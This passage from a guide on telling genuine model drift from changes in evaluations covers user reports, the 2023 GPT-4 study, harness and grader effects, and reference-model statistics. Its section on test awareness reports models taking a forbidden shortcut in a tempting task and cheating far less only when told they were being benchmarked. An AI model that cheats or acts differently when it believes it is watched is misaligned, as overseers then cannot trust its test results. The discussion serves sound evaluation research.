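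Outsiders can run only some of these checks. A customer can repeat a set of questions or simulate a long session, but only the provider can group results by server or read the full text that reaches the model.

### User reports as evidence

Users' complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, but a rise in complaints is weak evidence of drift. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a day, about 3.2% of users will see eight or more failures on a given day, at least twice the average of four. With a million users, that is 32,000 people who could honestly report that the model has got worse when it hasn't changed. Some will find other people's complaints online and feel confirmed. Users may also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. In both investigations, Anthropic found early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

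Reports of a specific symptom are much stronger evidence than vague complaints. A working model would hardly ever put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, so even a few such reports suggest a fault, whereas "it seems less intelligent" fits almost any explanation. Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find the Claude Code problems.

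The timing of complaints can also help, if someone compares it with a record of recent changes. Negative reports about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed how it distributed its traffic. The company did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine. Users had no record of changes, so they couldn't have made the connection.

Users can correctly notice a change but misidentify its cause. Anthropic denied in 2025 that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can't verify either statement. However, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort in Claude Code, knowing that this would make results slightly worse. Satisfied users can also mislead a company, as they did in OpenAI's trial.

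### What the published cases leave out

Companies are most likely to explain a change that many people have noticed and disliked. They rarely publish a detailed report on an update that improved a model or made it slightly worse at an uncommon task. They also have reason to blame a change on an accident or a rogue employee rather than on a decision by management.

These ten cases therefore can't show how often models change or which causes are most common. Changes to weights look rare among them, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Providers also haven't confirmed any of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected through hourly monitoring.

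## Telling a changed model from a changed evaluation

A falling score, like a rise in complaints, can have causes outside the model. The tester may have changed the questions, the harness or the grader between runs, or the test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. In an early study of ChatGPT, even a very large fall was hard to interpret.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated copies, called snapshots, so the researchers could give them the same questions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version of GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked exactly as written fell from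 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

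The fall in the programming score came from formatting. The June version put its code between rows of backticks, which many websites use to display code but Python can't run. *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a recount of the same answers without these marks, in which 35 of the 50 June programs passed instead of five.

Chen and colleagues published a revised version in October 2023. It includes scores for the programs with the extra text removed:

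| GPT-4's programs | Marked as written | Marked without extra text |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 52% | 52% |
| June version | 10% | 70% |

The right-hand column suggests that the model's programming improved, although a gain of nine problems out of 50 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 if the two scores are independent). The left-hand column still matters to users who run the answers automatically, because most would have failed even though the prompt asked for code only.

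The researchers also added 500 composite numbers to the test. Their published counts give these results for GPT-4:

| Numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version did better on composites (70.4%) than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, where it nearly always guessed "prime", because their composites were harder. They used products of two primes above 30, whereas about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30, and many are even or end in 5. On a mixture of primes and hard composites, both versions would probably have scored close to 50%, and the fall would have disappeared.

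Some drift remained after these corrections. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, writing 638 characters on average, but the June version did not and wrote about four. The same thing happened with a harder task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, little better than the score of about a third it would have got by always answering "1".

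Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% on this task in March and 32.0% in June. The whole decline therefore came from the model's response to that instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and expect updates to change behaviour far more than capability. By the definition used here, a change in behaviour is enough for drift. A user whose prompts relied on step-by-step answers had a real problem, even if a different prompt could have restored those answers.

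The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to see how much of this change could be chance. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so random variation explains only a small part of the change.

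### What can move a score when the model stays the same

Chen and colleagues could run both versions in the same set-up because OpenAI had kept the old one available. Most testers have only a score from a few months ago, and much besides the model may have changed since then:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A new request for short answers stops the model from writing out its working |
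| Tools | A coding agent loses access to the web |
| Time and computing limits | A busy server slows an agent down, and it runs out of time |
| Items | The benchmark's makers correct or remove faulty questions |
| Grader | A newer model marks the answers more strictly |
| Web pages | Someone posts the answers online, or a page that an agent needs disappears |
| Calculation | A corrected formula turns the same results into a different score |

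The computing-resource experiment mentioned at the beginning is one of the best measured cases of a changed evaluation. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest limit, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut that rate to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

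Removing the limit prevented few further crashes, but it raised the score by almost 4 points because the model could then use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing a large set of statistics packages before starting work. A tester who checked only the number of crashes would have missed most of the effect. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, increasing memory fivefold added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences below 3 points on such leaderboards unless the set-ups are known to match. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but they did not measure this.

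Changes to tools can have a much larger effect. When Cursor hid each project's version history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Anyone comparing the old and new scores without knowing about these changes would have concluded that both models had become far worse.

Correcting a benchmark can move scores just as far. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, and a model solves 56% of all the tasks but none of the broken ones. Removing the broken tasks would raise its score to 80%.

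A benchmark that involves searching the web can change without anyone editing it. For instance, as answers to BrowseComp spread online, the same agent might score higher on a later run.

### METR's new tasks and new harness

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, changed its tasks and its harness at the same time and published enough results to compare the effects. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

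1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of the two-hour tasks and a third of the four-hour ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

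For a few models, METR tried all four combinations of old and new tasks and harnesses. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

| o3's time horizon | Vivaria (old harness) | Inspect (new harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new harness lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones, so a single figure for its effect would be misleading. Chance may explain much of the difference, though, because the confidence intervals run from less than an hour to more than two hours.

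For a more precise comparison, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses and used paired tests to compare their scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old harness, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Changing the harness can therefore lower some models' scores and leave others roughly unchanged.

The revision also made progress look faster. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones, though the two calculations use slightly different sets of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents the old and new series separately, so readers can avoid comparing scores across the two.

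Scores can change without a new run. METR (2026) found that its software had been adding a penalty for steep curves that wasn't in its published formula. Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the models, tasks and recorded successes hadn't changed.

### New graders

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgments by language models that grade answers, finds that when testers replace the grader, adding or subtracting a few points often isn't enough to correct for the change. It also finds that a newer grader is not predictably stricter or more lenient.

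Suppose the old grader gives three essays 8, 6 and 4 points. The paper's advice depends on what the new grader does with the same essays:

| New scores | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | Every score fell by the same amount | Add 1 point to the new scores |
| 6, 8, 4 | Two essays changed places | Mark all the answers again with the same grader |
| 6, 6, 6 | The grader can't tell the essays apart | Don't use its scores |

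A grader can also change without the tester's knowledge, because it too may be a model behind an endpoint. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to detect this with anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The current grader marks the anchors at regular intervals. The answers and the human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the grader's marks means the grader has changed.

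The paper's experiments imitate two such changes. The first replaces the grader with a smaller model. The second keeps the same grader but adds instructions to penalize every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. If a firm made the second change without telling its testers, its product's ratings would fall even if the product stayed the same.

Anchors don't catch every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases in which the grader stays the same but agrees less with people because users have begun to ask different things. A fixed set of old answers can't reveal this, so testers also need people to grade a sample of recent ones.

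### What to save for later comparisons

The simplest precaution is to save every answer in full, not just its score. If the grader changes, the tester can score the old and new answers with both graders, as in the table of GPT-4's programs. This requires no new answers from the model and works even if the provider has withdrawn the old version. For agents, the tester also needs to save the files they produced and the record of their actions.

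Pinning means fixing the exact version of each part of the evaluation, including the prompts, items, harness, tools and grader. It prevents accidental changes, but it can't stop the web from changing or correct a faulty item. Dated snapshots give some protection against changes to the model, but providers eventually withdraw them. A snapshot's name also may not cover the software that serves the model, and faults in that software caused the problems with Claude in August 2025.

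Keeping the result for each item enables the paired comparison described at the beginning and shows which answers changed. If a model starts failing 40 items it used to pass and passing 40 it used to fail, its score stays the same, but a customer who depends on the newly failed items will notice. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study in which 21–28% of items reliably changed between versions. With only one answer per item from each version, the comparison missed 42% of those changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged items. Many of these errors cancel out in the overall score, so one answer per item can be enough to estimate how much the score changed, but identifying the affected items requires several answers for each.

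When a benchmark gets a new edition, testers can compare old and new results on the items both editions share. METR removed 15 of its 170 old tasks and changed the definitions of 40, which left 115 unchanged. A tester could compare two models on those 115 even if one was tested only on the old edition and the other only on the new one, as long as both tests used the same harness.

Shared items are the oldest, and if they have been public longer than the rest, newer models are more likely to have trained on them. The items kept in a revision may also be easier or harder than average, so a score on them isn't a substitute for a score on the full benchmark.

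The most general remedy is to run a reference model with fixed weights alongside the endpoint on each date. If the reference model's score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the evaluation has changed, even if the tester doesn't know what. An open model on the tester's own computers is the safest choice, because a provider can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated earlier, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

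### A worked comparison on 500 items

Suppose a firm tests an endpoint on 500 items in March and again in June, and updates its harness and grader in between. On both dates, it also runs a reference model in the same set-up as the endpoint. An item is "lost" if a model got it right in March and wrong in June, and "gained" if the reverse happened.

| Model | March | June | Lost | Gained | Change in points | Standard error |
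|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 82% | 76% | 50 | 20 | −6 | 1.65 |
| Reference model | 70% | 66% | 40 | 20 | −4 | 1.54 |

For L lost and G gained items out of n, the standard error of the change is

√(((L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)²)/n).

The endpoint's score fell by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of √((70/500 − (30/500)²)/500), or 1.65 points. The fall is more than three and a half standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Without a reference model, the firm would probably conclude that the provider had made the model worse.

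But the reference model can't have changed, and it fell by 4 points. Subtracting its fall leaves

6 − 4 = 2 points,

with a standard error of √(1.65² + 1.54²), or about 2.3 points. The p-value is 0.38, so the comparison doesn't show that the endpoint has drifted. If the reference model had stayed at 70%, losing 30 items and gaining 30, the remaining fall would have been 6 points with a p-value of about 0.008, which would be good evidence of drift.

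The result doesn't show that the endpoint is unchanged either, because the 95% confidence interval for its drift runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 2.4. With this much noise, the comparison would reliably detect only drifts of about 6.3 points or more. The firm could reduce the noise by using more items or collecting several answers to each.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two changes are independent. They are likely to be positively correlated, because both models answered the same items. For example, if the new grader wrongly rejects the correct answer to an item, both models may lose credit for it. A positive correlation would make the standard error smaller than 2.3 points. If the two models' item-by-item changes had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 1.9. The firm can avoid assuming independence by subtracting the reference model's change from the endpoint's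 change on each item and calculating the standard error from those 500 differences.

A temporary fault, such as the endpoint's servers being overloaded for an hour during the June run, could have caused many items to fail together. The formula would then understate the uncertainty. Spreading each run over several days makes such a fault less likely to matter.

### Whether the change affects both models alike

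The subtraction also assumes that the change in the evaluation took the same number of points from both models, which is harder to defend. If the new harness makes a fixed share of runs crash, the endpoint should lose more points than the reference model, because more of its runs would otherwise have succeeded. The reference model lost 5.7% of its correct answers. Losing the same proportion would take 4.7 points off the endpoint's 82%, leaving a drift of 1.3 points instead of 2.

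If the evaluation change instead reduced both models' odds of success by the same proportion, the endpoint would have fallen to about 79.1%, leaving 3.1 points. None of the three figures is statistically significant, so the firm reaches the same conclusion here. In a closer case, its conclusion could depend on which assumption it chose.

Cursor's results on SWE-bench Pro show that the effects can differ by much more. If a tester had used Opus 4.8 Max as the reference model for Composer 2.5 and adopted the stricter harness between two runs, Composer's score would have fallen by 20.7 points and Opus's by 14.1. The tester would have attributed the 6.6-point difference to drift, although neither model had changed.

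Using several reference models helps, especially if they resemble the endpoint in ability and how they use tools. The subtraction is more credible if their scores all move by similar amounts, but the tester shouldn't rely on their average if the amounts are very different.

If the old set-up still works, the firm can check more directly by running today's endpoint in both the old and new set-ups, as METR did with its harnesses. The difference between the two scores measures how the change in set-up affects this particular model. The firm can then compare the score from the old set-up with the original March score to look for drift. This doesn't help with changes the firm can't reverse, such as changes to web pages, so a reference model is still useful.

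### When a new version has seen the test

A provider may replace the model behind an endpoint with one trained on newer data that includes the benchmark. The new model's score may then be higher without any gain in ability, or stay level even though its ability is lower. Subtracting the change in a reference model's score doesn't correct for this, because the reference model has fixed weights and can't learn the benchmark's answers between runs.

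METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how hard it can be to settle such a case. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's time horizon by 5–10%, but it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one public task, training a small language model to chat, that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

We would expect that pattern if Opus 4.6 had trained on the public tasks, but when METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that involve making a program or model perform as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the difference reflects both a real strength and the small number of tasks. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't rule out exposure. Newly written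 questions, discussed earlier, would test for it better.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Some models recognize that they are being tested, and this can alter their behaviour. If a new version recognizes tests more often than the old one, its score may change even though it would behave the same way in ordinary use. A reference model can't correct for this either.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the test's results were distorted.

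Anthropic has tried to identify the cases in which awareness mattered, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the scores without that information.

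A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large and can differ between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
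|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model appears to have almost stopped cheating with the line, but the improvement is only half as large without it. The comparison involves a single task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative, so these figures may not apply to other tests. But they illustrate why testers can't assume that rewording a prompt will affect an old model and a new one in the same way.

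In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the model's success rate substantially in opposite directions.

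The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's prompt about the benchmark measuring behaviour may have helped Fable 5.2 guess the purpose. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

Test awareness doesn't always increase from one model version to the next. Forkast reported in 2026 that the evaluator Apollo Research had found explicit statements of test awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts include only written statements, so a drop may reflect either less awareness or fewer written signs of it.

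A model's ability to recognise a test is probably the most serious problem when testing honesty, safety and rule-following, because the model may be able to guess which behaviour the tester wants. It matters less for mathematics, where knowing that a problem comes from a benchmark doesn't reveal the answer. For behavioural tests, a tester can run both versions of the model with and without explicitly telling them that they are being tested, and include requests that closely resemble ordinary use. If the difference between versions depends heavily on these cues, the tester should report the separate results rather than a single estimate of drift.

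### What to check after an alarm

When a score falls or an endpoint probe raises an alarm, the first priority is to collect and save more answers, because the provider may reverse the change within hours. After that, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Look for failed runs. Count missing items, crashes, time-outs and answers that stop too early, and repeat the test on another day. Two runs of an unchanged agent can easily differ by 2 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found.
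2. Read a sample of the answers that went from right to wrong. A change in formatting, as with GPT-4's programs, is often obvious to a reader but invisible in the score.
3. Compare the records of the two set-ups, including the prompts, tools, limits, items, grader and formula. If the model gives its answers through a product, check the product's settings and recent updates too.
4. Mark the saved answers from both dates with both graders. If the fall disappears when the same grader marks everything, the grader caused it.
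5. Run the current endpoint in the old set-up, using only items that appear in both versions of the test.
6. Run the reference models again and subtract their change, with a standard error for the result.
7. If a difference remains, use short endpoint probes to look for independent evidence that the served model has changed. Then try new questions to check for exposure, and vary the signs that the model is being tested.
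8. Send the provider the dates, the settings and a few examples that reproduce the problem, and ask what changed.
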